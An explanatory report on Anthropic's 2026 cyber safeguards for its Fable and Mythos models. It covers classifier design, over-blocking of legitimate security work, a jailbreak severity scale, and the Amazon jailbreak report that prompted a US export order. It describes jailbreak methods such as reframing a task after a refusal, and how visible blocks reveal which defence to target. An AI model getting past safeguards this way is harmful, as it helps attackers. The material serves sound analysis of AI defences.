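To reduce compute, the researchers put a smaller classifier in front of the main one. It uses about a third as much compute and passes only about 10% of traffic on to the main classifier. If running the main classifier on all traffic takes 1 unit of compute, this arrangement takes 1/3 + 0.1, or about 0.43 units, most of it used by the small classifier because it processes all the traffic. Replacing the small classifier with a probe that uses almost no compute and escalates 5.5% of traffic reduces the total to about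 0.055 units, roughly an eighth as much.

| System | Computing cost of safeguards (first system = 100) | Serious breaks found | Real traffic blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then exchange classifier | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and exchange classifier together | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

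A serious break here means an attack that got substantial answers to more than five of eight questions about weapons. Red teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final system, and nobody found a universal jailbreak. According to Anthropic, the system uses about 1% of the computing power needed to run the model.

The saving in compute is large and follows from the design. The evidence that the final system is harder to break is weaker because it rests on so few serious breaks. At the first system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced three or four, so finding only one could partly be luck. The systems also guarded different models, and the researchers changed the questions and rewards during the testing. No one in the paid programme found a universal jailbreak for the version with two classifiers in sequence, but expert red teamers outside it did, with substantial effort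 and automated tools.

Anthropic describes the fall in false positives from 0.38% to 0.05% as an 87% reduction, but the first figure represents only about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, and the increase was not statistically significant. Cunningham and colleagues found that a later version of the two-classifier design blocked only 0.073% of real traffic, so most of the improvement came before the probe was added.

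All these tests used questions about weapons, which a model can answer in one reply. Fable's cyber safeguards have to monitor an agent through long programming sessions, where harmful and harmless work look more alike. The 2026 results therefore support the design but don't show how well it works against hacking.

### What happens after a block

Fable 5.2 sends blocked biology requests to Opus 5 but still sends blocked cyber requests to the older Opus 4.8, according to Help Net Security. Anthropic probably kept the older model for cyber requests because it is less able to write exploits. Anthropic reported in June that Opus 4.8 wrote a working exploit in 8.8% of trials in the Firefox test described earlier. Its September figure for Opus 5 on the same test was 52.4%.

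After a fallback in Anthropic's apps, the conversation stays with Opus until the user switches back, according to Anthropic's help text, which Constellation Research quoted. Users can also turn off automatic switching.

When developers call Fable from their own software, a block arrives as a normal response rather than an error. Anthropic's developer guide, *Refusals and fallback*, explains that the response carries the label "refusal". Responses in which the model itself declines carry the same label, but developers can identify a block by a separate field that names the classifier, according to Anthropic's billing guide. They pay nothing for a request blocked before any output, and if they retry it on another model, Anthropic refunds the extra cost of having that model process the stored conversation again.

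An outright refusal would leave a user whose harmless request triggered the classifier without an answer. Fallback usually gives them a useful one, since Opus 4.8 was the newest Opus model when Fable launched. False positives therefore do less harm, so Anthropic can use a wider safety margin, meaning that it deliberately blocks more requests that are probably harmless. However, Opus has its own safeguards and may also block the request. Anthropic suggests that users edit their message and try again if this happens, and that those doing legitimate defensive work apply for verified access to Opus.

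Attackers can edit and retry too, and a visible block shows them which attempts failed. Developers' software can also distinguish a block from the model's own refusal, so an attacker can work out which defence to target. An outright refusal with the same label would reveal just as much. To withhold this information, Anthropic would have to hide the switch, as it briefly did with its safeguard on AI development.

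In its internal tests, Anthropic assumes that attackers have this information. In one test, according to Anthropic, a helpful-only model plays the attacker and can send the protected model up to 400 requests per task. The attacker can detect when the safeguards block a request, and it can return to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else.

Attackers also need to know whether an answer that gets through is useful. In the 2025 demonstration, an automated grader gave participants this information. Anthropic pointed out that a real attacker would have to find out by following the instructions, which is slow and difficult for chemical weapons. Hackers can check much more easily, by running an exploit on their own copy of the target software.

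Anthropic can also learn from blocks. Once a product is in use, the company can investigate accounts that repeatedly trigger them and retrain the classifier on what it finds, so a technique that took an attacker days to develop may soon stop working. During the demonstration, however, it left the classifiers unchanged so that participants had a fixed target.

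## Which requests are blocked, and the cost of caution

After restoring access to Fable 5 in July 2026, Anthropic published a list of what it wants the model's cyber classifiers to block. The list sorts cybersecurity work into four categories, from clearly dangerous to clearly harmless.

### Four categories of cyber use

| Category | Examples | What Anthropic wants Fable's classifiers to do |
|---|---|---|
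| Prohibited use | Writing ransomware; sabotaging power or water systems; sending stolen data to an attacker | Block all of it |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (attacking a client's systems with permission); writing exploits; finding flaws that other widely available models would miss | Block it |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems; finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow much of it, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
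| Benign use | Debugging; installing patches; responding to a break-in; taking malware apart to see how it works | Allow it |

Anthropic acknowledges that defenders regularly practise evading detection and moving data out of a network, but it prohibits both because they can do great harm and often appear in real attacks. The high-risk dual-use category covers the daily work of professional testers, who imitate attackers to find weaknesses. Anthropic expects to block this category in Fable until it can better limit access to people it knows to be legitimate.

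The cyber classifiers don't cover scams without malware, cheating in games or theft from cryptocurrency wallets, though Anthropic has separate classifiers for some of the topics they leave out.

### The safety margin

The safety margin is the set of requests that the developer blocks even though they are probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones get through. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Anthropic mainly wants to stop requests with at least a 30% chance of being harmful, but sets the blocking threshold at 5% because its estimates are unreliable. The safety margin is then the requests from 5% up to 30%. If ten requests each have a 10% chance of being harmful, the system blocks all ten, although about nine are harmless.

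In that case the classifier has worked as intended. It makes a mistake if it gives a score of 40% to a plainly harmless request, such as one for help installing a patch. Retraining can correct such mistakes without letting more attacks through. But shrinking the margin means raising the threshold, which usually lets some harmful requests through. Users can't tell whether a block was deliberate or mistaken, because they see the same notice either way.

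Anthropic gave Fable 5 a much wider margin than any earlier model. A wide margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks, because a jailbreak that lowers the score only slightly will mostly let through harmless requests.

Anthropic has used "false positive" in two senses. In June it applied the term to harmless requests that fall within the margin. Its September system card defines false positives as uses "the classifier is not intended to block", which seems to exclude harmless requests that Anthropic blocks on purpose. A model can therefore have fewer false positives in the September sense and still block a lot of harmless work.

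### Why most blocks stop harmless work

Attacks are rare, so most of the sessions that even an accurate filter blocks are harmless. If 1,000 of a million sessions are harmful, a cautious filter might catch 99% of the harmful sessions and wrongly block 4% of the others. A looser filter might catch 95% and wrongly block 0.5%.

| | Cautious filter | Looser filter |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful sessions blocked | 990 | 950 |
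| Harmful sessions missed | 10 | 50 |
| Harmless sessions blocked | 39,960 | 4,995 |
| Share of blocks that are wrong | 98% | 84% |

The general formula is:

share of blocks that are wrong = f(1 − h) / (f(1 − h) + ch)

Here h is the share of sessions that are harmful, c is the share of harmful sessions that the filter catches, and f is the share of harmless sessions that it blocks. When h is very small, f must also be very small for most blocks to be correct. In this example, a filter that catches 95% of harmful sessions would need to block fewer than 0.1% of harmless ones.

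The cautious filter may still be the better choice. It stops 40 more harmful sessions and blocks 34,965 more harmless ones, or about 874 for each extra harmful session. That is worthwhile if missing a harmful session does more damage, on average, than 874 unnecessary blocks. An unnecessary block does little damage if Opus 4.8 then gives a good answer. Many harmful sessions would do no damage, but a few could lead to very damaging attacks. The expected damage from a missed session increases with the model's skill, and Anthropic gave Fable 5.1's greater cyber capability as its reason for choosing a wider margin.

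Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that less than 5% of sessions triggered Fable's safeguards at launch. That figure includes blocks for biology, chemistry and distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing one), so the share for cybersecurity alone was lower.

An average also doesn't show which users are blocked. If 3% of sessions were security work and the safeguards blocked all of them, the average block rate would be only 3%, but security workers would never get an answer from Fable. CovertSwarm's *Claude Fable 5*, a blog post by a company that tests its clients' security, makes the same point about a 5% average, saying that this 5% is the work that security workers do.

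thezvi defended the caution on the grounds that the realistic alternative to getting Opus 5% of the time was getting it 100% of the time. That offers little to a security team whose requests nearly all go to Opus, though such a team is no worse off than before the release. thezvi also wanted Anthropic to reduce the rate to 1% and then to 0.1%.

### Researchers' complaints in June 2026

Security researchers began complaining within hours of the launch. Bai (2026), in *I guardrails di Claude Fable 5 fanno scattare falsi positivi*, reported several of their objections. Valentina Palmiotti of X-Force, IBM's security research group, wrote that Fable refused anything even loosely related to cybersecurity, including reading a blog post. Matt Suiche, a veteran of the field, thought the safeguards were reacting to keywords. Rob T. Lee, chief AI officer at the SANS Institute, which trains security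 professionals, told CSO that Fable had sent routine work on incident response, detection and basic forensics to Opus 4.8.

Lee's experience seems inconsistent with Anthropic's stated aims, because the list published in July classes incident response as benign. Suiche's explanation doesn't match the design, in which a probe and a trained classifier score the exchange. But if the threshold is low, security vocabulary might raise the score enough to cause a block, and users would see much the same behaviour as with a keyword filter. CSO suggested that the classifiers might be detecting security topics in general instead of separating benign activity from malicious. These were a few people's first impressions, so they don't show how often such blocks happened.

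Willison (2026), endorsing an objection by the security researcher Katie Moussouris, argued that coding models are meant to fix bugs, and that security flaws are the most important bugs to fix. If so, a filter can't block security repairs without also blocking some ordinary programming.

According to Bai, Anthropic conceded that the filters were stricter than ideal and said it would narrow them as soon as possible. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, also called them a little too reactive. But the classifier Anthropic introduced in July flagged more harmless coding, so the problem got worse for some users before it improved.

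### Source code and compiled binaries

Finding flaws in software is the hardest activity to classify, because it is necessary both for repairing them and for exploiting them. For Fable 5, Anthropic tried to block searches for flaws that other widely available models would miss and allow searches for flaws they could find. This distinction is difficult to apply because a request to check a program reads the same whether the program contains a simple error or one that only a leading expert would spot, and often nobody knows which until the search is over. The distinction also changes whenever another developer releases a better model.

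Anthropic defended allowing some flaw finding by citing the security community's long-held view that finding flaws and disclosing them responsibly helps defenders more than attackers. This view supports helping researchers who report what they find, but an attacker who finds a flaw won't disclose it. Whether open access helps defenders overall therefore depends partly on how many users are researchers or attackers and how quickly defenders fix flaws.

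Anthropic set a different rule for Opus 5, letting everyone use it to search for flaws in source code (the text programmers write) but still blocking searches in compiled binaries (the machine instructions computers run). The same rule later applied to Fable 5.1. Anthropic reasoned that checking source code is a normal part of developing software, and that letting professionals and hobbyists do it will mean fewer new flaws. It sees searching binaries as more often an attacker's technique, used by people who don't have the source code.

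Under this rule, having the source code is rough evidence that someone has a legitimate reason to examine the program. The evidence is fairly good for a bank's internal software or a commercial product whose maker keeps the code private, but very weak for open-source software, because anyone can download the code. Searches of public code can also find many flaws. Bai reported that the Mythos-class model found more than 23,000 critical flaws in major code repositories during Project Glasswing.

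The rule also hinders some defenders. A hospital that buys a medical device may receive only the compiled software, and Fable won't search it for flaws. Anthropic accepts that some people have innocent reasons for examining binaries. It also classes reverse-engineering malware as benign, although malware often arrives as a binary. The classifier therefore has to distinguish studying how a malicious program works from looking for flaws in a legitimate one.

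Letting models search source code for flaws is less risky because Anthropic still blocks exploit writing. In one of its tests, models with their safeguards off searched open-source programs for flaws and tried to exploit them. Opus 5 made at least some progress on 79.4% of targets, and Mythos 5 did so on 80%. But Opus 5 reached the top score, which required hijacking the program's flow of control, on only 4 targets, compared with 13 for Mythos 5. Someone who uses a public model to find a flaw may still need considerable skill to turn that flaw into an attack.

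The same results suggest that blocking Fable from searching source code for flaws would achieve little once Opus 5 was available, since Opus 5 finds them nearly as well. However, Anthropic created this situation by allowing Opus 5 to do these searches.

### Measured changes since launch

Anthropic measures coverage as the share of harmful examples, both prohibited and high-risk dual use, that a model's safeguards flag. Opus 5's safeguards flagged nearly as large a share as Fable 5's. Fable 5.1's flagged every example, so the test can't measure any improvement beyond that. Anthropic tests resistance to deliberate jailbreaks separately.

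The company also measured how often the safeguards block defensive work. For flaw finding, it sampled traffic that its probes had picked out and used a language model to grade it. For defensive coding, it took cyber-related sessions from Opus 4.7 and 4.8 and used a language model to identify the purely defensive ones.

Opus 5 blocked both kinds of defensive work significantly less often than Fable 5 did, but it blocked searches in binaries only slightly less often. Fable 5.1 blocked flaw finding about as often as Opus 5. It blocked defensive coding significantly less often than Fable 5 but more often than Opus 5.

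The direction of these results is probably right, since Anthropic had changed the rules to allow more. But a language model that grades a session has much the same information as the classifier, so it can judge only whether the session looks defensive. The coding sessions also came from people using Opus models, and Fable's users may give it longer and more complicated tasks.

Help Net Security reported that Fable 5.2 had about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 in Anthropic's early testing across its chat, coding and office-work products. Cyber blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%. thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* describes the new cyber safeguards as similar to those of Opus 5.5. Fable still blocks penetration testing and exploit writing. TecnoAndroid's *Claude Mythos 5.2 scova più bug* reports that it also blocks some research on binaries.

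TecnoAndroid described the 60% as a fall in unnecessary blocks, while Help Net Security described it as a fall in all cyber blocks. The difference is small for users, because most blocks are probably unnecessary. The cautious filter in the example above blocks 40,950 sessions, and a 60% cut would remove 24,570 of those blocks. At most 990 of the removed blocks could have stopped harmful sessions, so at least about 96% of them would have been unnecessary.

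By the same arithmetic, the figure is almost useless for judging safety, because the total might have fallen by 60% even if the filter had stopped catching harmful sessions altogether. Anthropic says that Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as Fable 5.1's, but that claim needs evidence from other tests.

After the rules changed, safeguards still blocked some requests that appear to belong in Anthropic's benign category. TecnoAndroid reported that Fable 5.1's safeguards treated a request to connect to a cloud server as high-risk, although Fable had set up the cloud account itself. Le Goff's *Claude Fable 5.2 réduit les faux positifs de 55 %* mentions an independent evaluation in which a request for a plan to strengthen an application's defences was rerouted from Fable 5.2 to Opus 4.8.

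### What the content of a request can't show

Better training should reduce mistakes of this kind, but it can't remove the main difficulty with high-risk dual use. Anthropic says that legitimate work in this category differs from harmful work in who is doing it and under what authorisation. A filter that checks only the content of a request can't determine either, so when a tester and an intruder send the same request, it must block both or allow both.

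Such a filter can at best estimate what share of the people who send a given request are intruders. If 1 in 50 is an intruder, blocking the request turns away 49 testers for every intruder. More training data may make the estimate more accurate, but nothing in the text shows which of the 50 is the intruder. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* proposes judging requests by their likely effect on attack and defence, which helps a developer decide whether 1 in 50 is too many but doesn't identify the intruder either.

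A real session often contains more clues to the user's intent than a single request does. An intruder might mention a stolen password, or a supposed test might turn into an attempt to destroy the client's backups. A classifier that follows the whole session can catch people who reveal their intent in these ways, but a careful intruder will avoid leaving such clues.

The missing information has to come from outside the conversation, for example from identity checks. These checks matter most for high-risk dual use, which Anthropic's safeguards for Opus 5 count as harmful only at the general level of access. The safeguards count prohibited use as harmful without that qualification. Anthropic says security teams can now apply through the Cyber Verification Program for advanced cyber capabilities on Mythos 5.2, Opus 5.5 and some other models. The programme did not include Mythos 5.1 when that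 model came out in September, so Anthropic recommended verified access to Opus 5 to people whose security work Fable blocked.

Verification also lets the public product be strict while turning away fewer legitimate testers. If 40 of the 49 testers in the example move to a verified product, only nine testers and one intruder still send the request to the public one. Blocking it there turns away nine testers instead of 49. This works only if legitimate testers can get verified easily and few intruders pass the same checks.

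Even a reliable identity check establishes only who is asking. A verified security company could still attack a system without permission, by mistake or on purpose. To rule that out, Anthropic would also need evidence about the target, such as proof that the customer owns it or has the owner's consent. Claude Security avoids part of this problem by restricting the task instead of the user, which is presumably why Anthropic offers it to customers it hasn't vetted.

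## What counts as a jailbreak, and how serious it is

Users sometimes get past Fable's safeguards by changing the way they ask. They may get a working exploit, or they may get something no more dangerous than help with routine security work, since Anthropic also blocks many harmless requests on purpose.

### Minor, narrow and universal jailbreaks

Anthropic divided jailbreaks into three kinds when it restored access to Fable 5. A minor jailbreak gets a request past the safeguards, but the request lies within the safety margin, so it is very unlikely to do harm. For example, a user might get a list of the services running on a public server. A narrow harmful jailbreak unblocks one harmful behaviour, such as writing an exploit for one kind of flaw. A universal jailbreak unblocks a whole class of harmful tasks, so the same technique might also produce ransomware and code that hides from antivirus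 software.

A jailbreak's breadth matters because most attacks take several steps. An intruder may have to find a flaw, exploit it, take over more of the network and copy data out without setting off an alarm. Someone with a narrow jailbreak gets help with one of these steps and has to do the rest alone or find more jailbreaks. Anthropic therefore considers most narrow jailbreaks low to moderate in severity. At the end of June, it classed every Fable 5 jailbreak reported by then as minor.

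The number of minor jailbreaks is a poor measure of a product's safety because it depends on where the developer sets the safety margin. A developer with no margin would have no minor jailbreaks. When Anthropic widened the margin for Fable 5, some requests that earlier models answered began to require a jailbreak.

### Pliny's claim

Shortly after Fable 5 launched in June 2026, a red teamer known online as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have "liberated" it using several AI agents. Pliny posted screenshots of answers about cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation, along with what was supposedly Fable's system prompt. Anthropic told the trade publication SecurityWeek that the posts did not show a jailbreak of Fable's safety systems (*Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*).

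Anthropic said Pliny had persuaded the model to continue after it declined, a weakness that nearly all language models share. The classifiers stay on even when a user talks the model out of a refusal. Anthropic also concluded that some of the answers had not come from Fable 5, and that the others contained only general information from public sources. A wider review of recent use found no sign that anyone had got dangerous material past the safeguards.

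Pliny may well have jailbroken the model in the ordinary sense of the word, since trained refusals are one of Fable's safeguards. Anthropic used a narrower definition, under which a true jailbreak must bypass the core safeguards and give meaningful help with something dangerous. Anthropic's better argument is that an attacker could have looked up everything in the answers. This relies on Anthropic's own reading of the screenshots, though anyone else could check the same examples against public sources. Anthropic also doesn't count revealing a system prompt as a cybersecurity risk, and it publishes its system prompts itself.

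### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

In early July, Anthropic published a draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Project Glasswing partners. It wanted to give developers and governments a common way to describe how serious a particular jailbreak is. The scale has five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below.

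A jailbreak gets a score on each of four axes:

| Axis | What it measures | High score | Low score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Expert-level results, or a large saving of time for experts | Nothing that other tools can't already do |
| Breadth | How many targets or kinds of attack the technique works on | Many different tasks | A single flaw |
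| Ease of weaponisation | How little effort it takes to turn the technique into an attack | Works on the first or second try | Needs skilled prompting and many retries |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Already public, or very easy to find | Takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret |

Capability gain is about how much hacking skill a jailbreak provides, while ease of weaponisation depends on how much skill with language models an attacker needs to use it. A jailbreak that produces expert-level exploits after weeks of careful prompting would score high on capability gain and low on ease of weaponisation. Unreliable answers reduce the capability gain. If a jailbroken model writes ten exploits and only an expert can tell which one works, the attacker still has to supply much of the expertise.

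Anthropic adds the four scores to get a provisional level. Addition makes sense if each point multiplies the danger. If each point tripled it, for example, two points for capability gain and one for breadth would make a jailbreak 3² × 3 = 27 times as dangerous. Adding the points first gives the same result, 3³.

Adding up points for each axis would overrate a jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new. It would still get points for breadth and ease, though it is harmless however widely it works. Anthropic therefore rates a jailbreak CJS-0 if the capability gain is zero, without considering the other axes. By that rule, Pliny's examples would count as a jailbreak of no severity, if Anthropic was right about them.

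Adding the scores can also put very different jailbreaks on the same level. In an invented example, a public trick that helps novices a little might score 1 for capability gain, 1 for breadth, 2 for ease and 2 for discoverability, a total of 6. A secret technique that takes great effort but produces expert-level attacks might score 4, 1, 1 and 0, which is also 6. The developer would have to fix the public trick immediately to do any good, but would probably have more time to deal with the secret one.

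Partly for such cases, Anthropic can set the final level above the calculated one, but never below it. It might raise the level if a single answer is dangerous enough on its own, such as one revealing an unknown critical flaw in widely used software. It might also do so if no fix is likely soon, or if the jailbreak is much more dangerous when combined with others that are still open.

*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) reports Anthropic's examples for both ends of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that switches off safe behaviour across many kinds of attack is CJS-4. A harmless demonstration of a database attack, taken from common tutorials, is CJS-0.

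Another set of examples uses Log4Shell, a flaw made public in December 2021 in widely used logging software. Anthropic imagines a jailbroken model finding the flaw that month, when by assumption no other tool or model could. The capability gain is large, because an attacker would have a way into a great many systems that nobody knew to protect. If a jailbroken model produces essentially the same output today, the capability gain is zero, because every scanner detects the flaw, and the jailbreak drops to CJS-0.

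The example works better for a single answer than for a technique, because a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell might also get it to find flaws that no scanner detects. A tester would also have to try the technique on harder targets before giving it a score of zero.

Anthropic has since used the scale's language in its own testing, writing in September that it had found no evidence of a "critical severity jailbreak" for Fable 5.1. That would be true even if testers had found jailbreaks at the level below, which is still serious.

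### The Amazon report and the order of 12 June

Governments and developers had no such scale in June, when they disagreed about a real case. Anthropic had told the US government several times that it planned to release Fable 5 on 9 June, and the government had not objected, according to a source close to the company quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). On the evening of 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials about a report in which Amazon researchers described getting past Fable's safeguards. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning.

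Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read the report after Anthropic asked for her opinion, and described it in her company's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers tested Fable 5 on open-source code with known flaws and on new code in which they had planted flaws. The model refused a direct request but complied when they reframed the task. They then turned its output into test scripts through several manual steps. According to Anthropic, the model also wrote code in one case showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw.

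Officials spent hours on Friday 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. Anthropic's side told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both products down, without explaining the threat. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required a licence before any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States, could have access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality at short notice, so it suspended both products for everyone that evening.

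The order used export law in a new way. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the Commerce Department had consistently held that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. One Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), law professor Rozenshtein found the legal basis plausible but the facts unclear.

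### What the government and Anthropic argued

The letter cited an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use or obtain the models, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, which relied on a copy Reuters had seen. Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the security concern, so most of the government's public case about the jailbreak comes from officials and their allies.

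David Sacks, the White House's former lead adviser on AI, wrote that the jailbreak made a "cyber weapon" operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that administration officials went further, claiming that the workaround opened the full cyber abilities of Mythos. One of them accused the company of recklessness. A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had ever refused to fix anything.

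In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee that the order was based on the government's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model and "wasn't based on a phone call". Kessler said such assessments were the job of another part of the department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models (S&P Global, 2026). Other departments had not reviewed the order, and Kessler said no such review was needed.

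The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the order. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* connected it to suspicions that a Chinese organisation had gained access to Mythos. If officials believed that, they had grounds for concern even if the Amazon report was trivial. Better classifiers on Fable would not have addressed that concern, because someone with access to Mythos does not need to get past them.

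Critics suspected a political motive, because the government had already blacklisted Anthropic over the company's limits on military use of its models. CyberScoop reported that Senator Mark Warner asked whether objective security concerns were driving the decision. Sacks denied any link to the earlier dispute, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026).

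Anthropic set out its position on the day of the order in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It had seen a demonstration in which the technique found a few minor flaws, all already known. Other public models could find the same flaws without any bypass. Anthropic argued that a narrow jailbreak should not be a reason to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It said that every developer's safeguards have such weaknesses and that the same standard would halt nearly all new releases. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted this done through a transparent process set out in law.

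More than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic. Moussouris, one of the signatories, argued that the researchers had simply asked for the kind of help defenders need every day. She was well placed to judge, but she knew the report only because Anthropic had shown it to her. She told The Atlantic that the company was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026).

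### Testing, retraining and return

Over the next two weeks, Anthropic reviewed the evidence with the government and Amazon. It found that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws that Fable had found. It also tried to reproduce the exploit code with eight other models, and all of them succeeded, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5.

On 26 June Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 to return for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees. The restrictions on Fable 5 stayed in place, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The product with weaker safeguards came back first, which fits the government's stated worry about who might obtain the models, because it could check a short list of organisations but not the general public. Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time.

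Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. In the remaining cases, Anthropic says, the model may give some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker. The 99% figure covers only this technique, which the classifier was built to stop.

According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Their judgement on the old safeguards is striking because CAISI belongs to the department that had imposed the order. But it reached the public in Anthropic's words, and it concerns the safeguards' general strength. *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, a Resilient Cyber newsletter article on the scale, goes further than Anthropic's account and credits CAISI with verifying the 99% figure.

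Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, citing a new evaluation of the risks the models "now presented", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable 5 returned the next day. Moussouris had predicted that any fix would make the model worse for defenders. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she wrote that the fix had done so, because the new classifier sent more coding and debugging work to Opus 4.8. By September Anthropic allowed Fable 5.1 to search source code for flaws, so at least part of what the Amazon researchers got would no longer have required a bypass.

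### How the case would score

On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon report would score CJS-0. Weaker models could produce the same results, so the capability gain is zero and the scoring stops. If scoring had continued, the technique might have earned some points for discoverability, because reframing a task takes no special knowledge. It would have lost some for ease of weaponisation because of its manual steps.

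Anthropic also calls the jailbreak minor, which is harder to reconcile with its own definitions. It aims to block exploit writing as high-risk dual use, not merely as a precaution, so by category the exploit code lies outside the safety margin. The case for low severity therefore depends almost entirely on how many weaker models could write the same code.

The comparison is good evidence about the flaws in the report but weaker evidence about the technique, because weaker models are likely to find many of the known and planted flaws that researchers use to check answers. A test of whether the technique unlocks Mythos's special skills would need flaws that the weaker models miss. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of those skills and officials said it exposed all of them, but neither described such a test. The published evidence favours Anthropic, since Moussouris and (by Anthropic's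 account) CAISI, who both had access to more information than the headlines gave, reached conclusions closer to its view.

### Objections to the scale

The company that draws up the scale also sells the product and scores its own failures. Resilient Cyber compares this to software vendors running their own system for rating flaws, and would prefer that an independent body run it, such as OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security standards. OWASP is already developing a broader scheme, the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS), which also covers problems such as poisoned training data. Adam Gleave leads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many of the leading developers. He writes in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that these developers still dispute how severe FAR.AI's findings are and decide alone when to fix them.

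Anthropic's rule against lowering a calculated score partly answers this objection, but the company can still give a low score in the first place, and a zero for capability gain ends the process. Its promise to give government testers early access to models and safeguards is more useful, because the testers could then work out a score themselves. Other developers are helping to write the scale. They have a commercial reason to oppose lenient scores for Anthropic, but they share its interest in a standard that makes jailbreaks look manageable.

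The moving baseline also causes a problem if two companies sell models that can both write a certain kind of exploit when jailbroken. Each company can give its own jailbreak a capability gain of zero because the other's model can do the same thing. Both scores are correct, since fixing only one model would not stop an attacker, but fixing both would. The *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, treats the choice of baseline as an open question.

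Anthropic would reply that a score should measure how much a particular jailbreak adds to the danger, and that blocking something attackers can get elsewhere mostly hurts defenders. This argument is convincing when the alternative is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and nobody can recall, but less convincing when it is another company's product, whose safeguards that company could tighten. In the Amazon case, Anthropic said the other models needed no bypass to find the flaws, so the two-company problem did not arise.

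An attacker might also combine many answers that each look harmless. The scale deals with this in two ways. A technique that works on many tasks scores higher for breadth, partly because it is more likely to cover every step of an attack, and Anthropic can raise the level when several open jailbreaks are worse together. But if each answer alone adds nothing to existing tools, the scoring stops before breadth is considered. It is unclear whether Anthropic could still raise the level in that case. The scale would work better if testers measured the capability gain over a whole attack, comparing how far someone gets with and without the jailbreak.

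Resilient Cyber also objects that the four axes leave out the setting. A jailbreak of a customer service chatbot matters much less than the same jailbreak of an agent that controls a company's servers. The older system for rating software flaws, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), had a similar weakness. It rated how bad a flaw could be in theory without considering whether anyone was exploiting it, and the US government eventually stopped using it to set repair deadlines. Anthropic does consider current attacks when deciding how fast to respond. For example, it promises to start work immediately on a jailbreak that attackers are using to cause devastating damage to power grids or banks. None of the four axes measures whether attackers are using a jailbreak, so Anthropic would have to account for that by raising the level.

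## What red teaming has found

Before Amazon's report reached officials in June 2026, Anthropic and several outside groups working at its request had attacked Fable 5's cyber safeguards. Anthropic wrote in its June system card that it did not expect the classifiers to be perfect, but did expect them to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. It planned to update them quickly if a universal jailbreak became public. The most important result of each test is therefore how much work a useful jailbreak took.

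### The tasks

Anthropic wrote a set of attack tasks for most of this testing. The tasks included exploiting flaws, writing ransomware or worms (programs that copy themselves from one machine to another) and breaking into a target system. They ranged in length from a few commands to a long session. A jailbreak was task-specific (narrow) if it got the protected model to finish one task, and universal if it worked on most or all of them.

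Anthropic chose tasks that two older models, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, could usually complete. Fable had more than enough skill for these tasks, so if it failed at one, the likely reason was a refusal or a block. But a success on such a task doesn't show whether an attacker could also access the skills that set Mythos apart from older models.

Many testers attacked a modified Opus 4.8 instead of Fable. Its safeguards were very similar to Fable's, but the model itself may have refused more readily or less readily than Fable.

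### Anthropic's automated attacker

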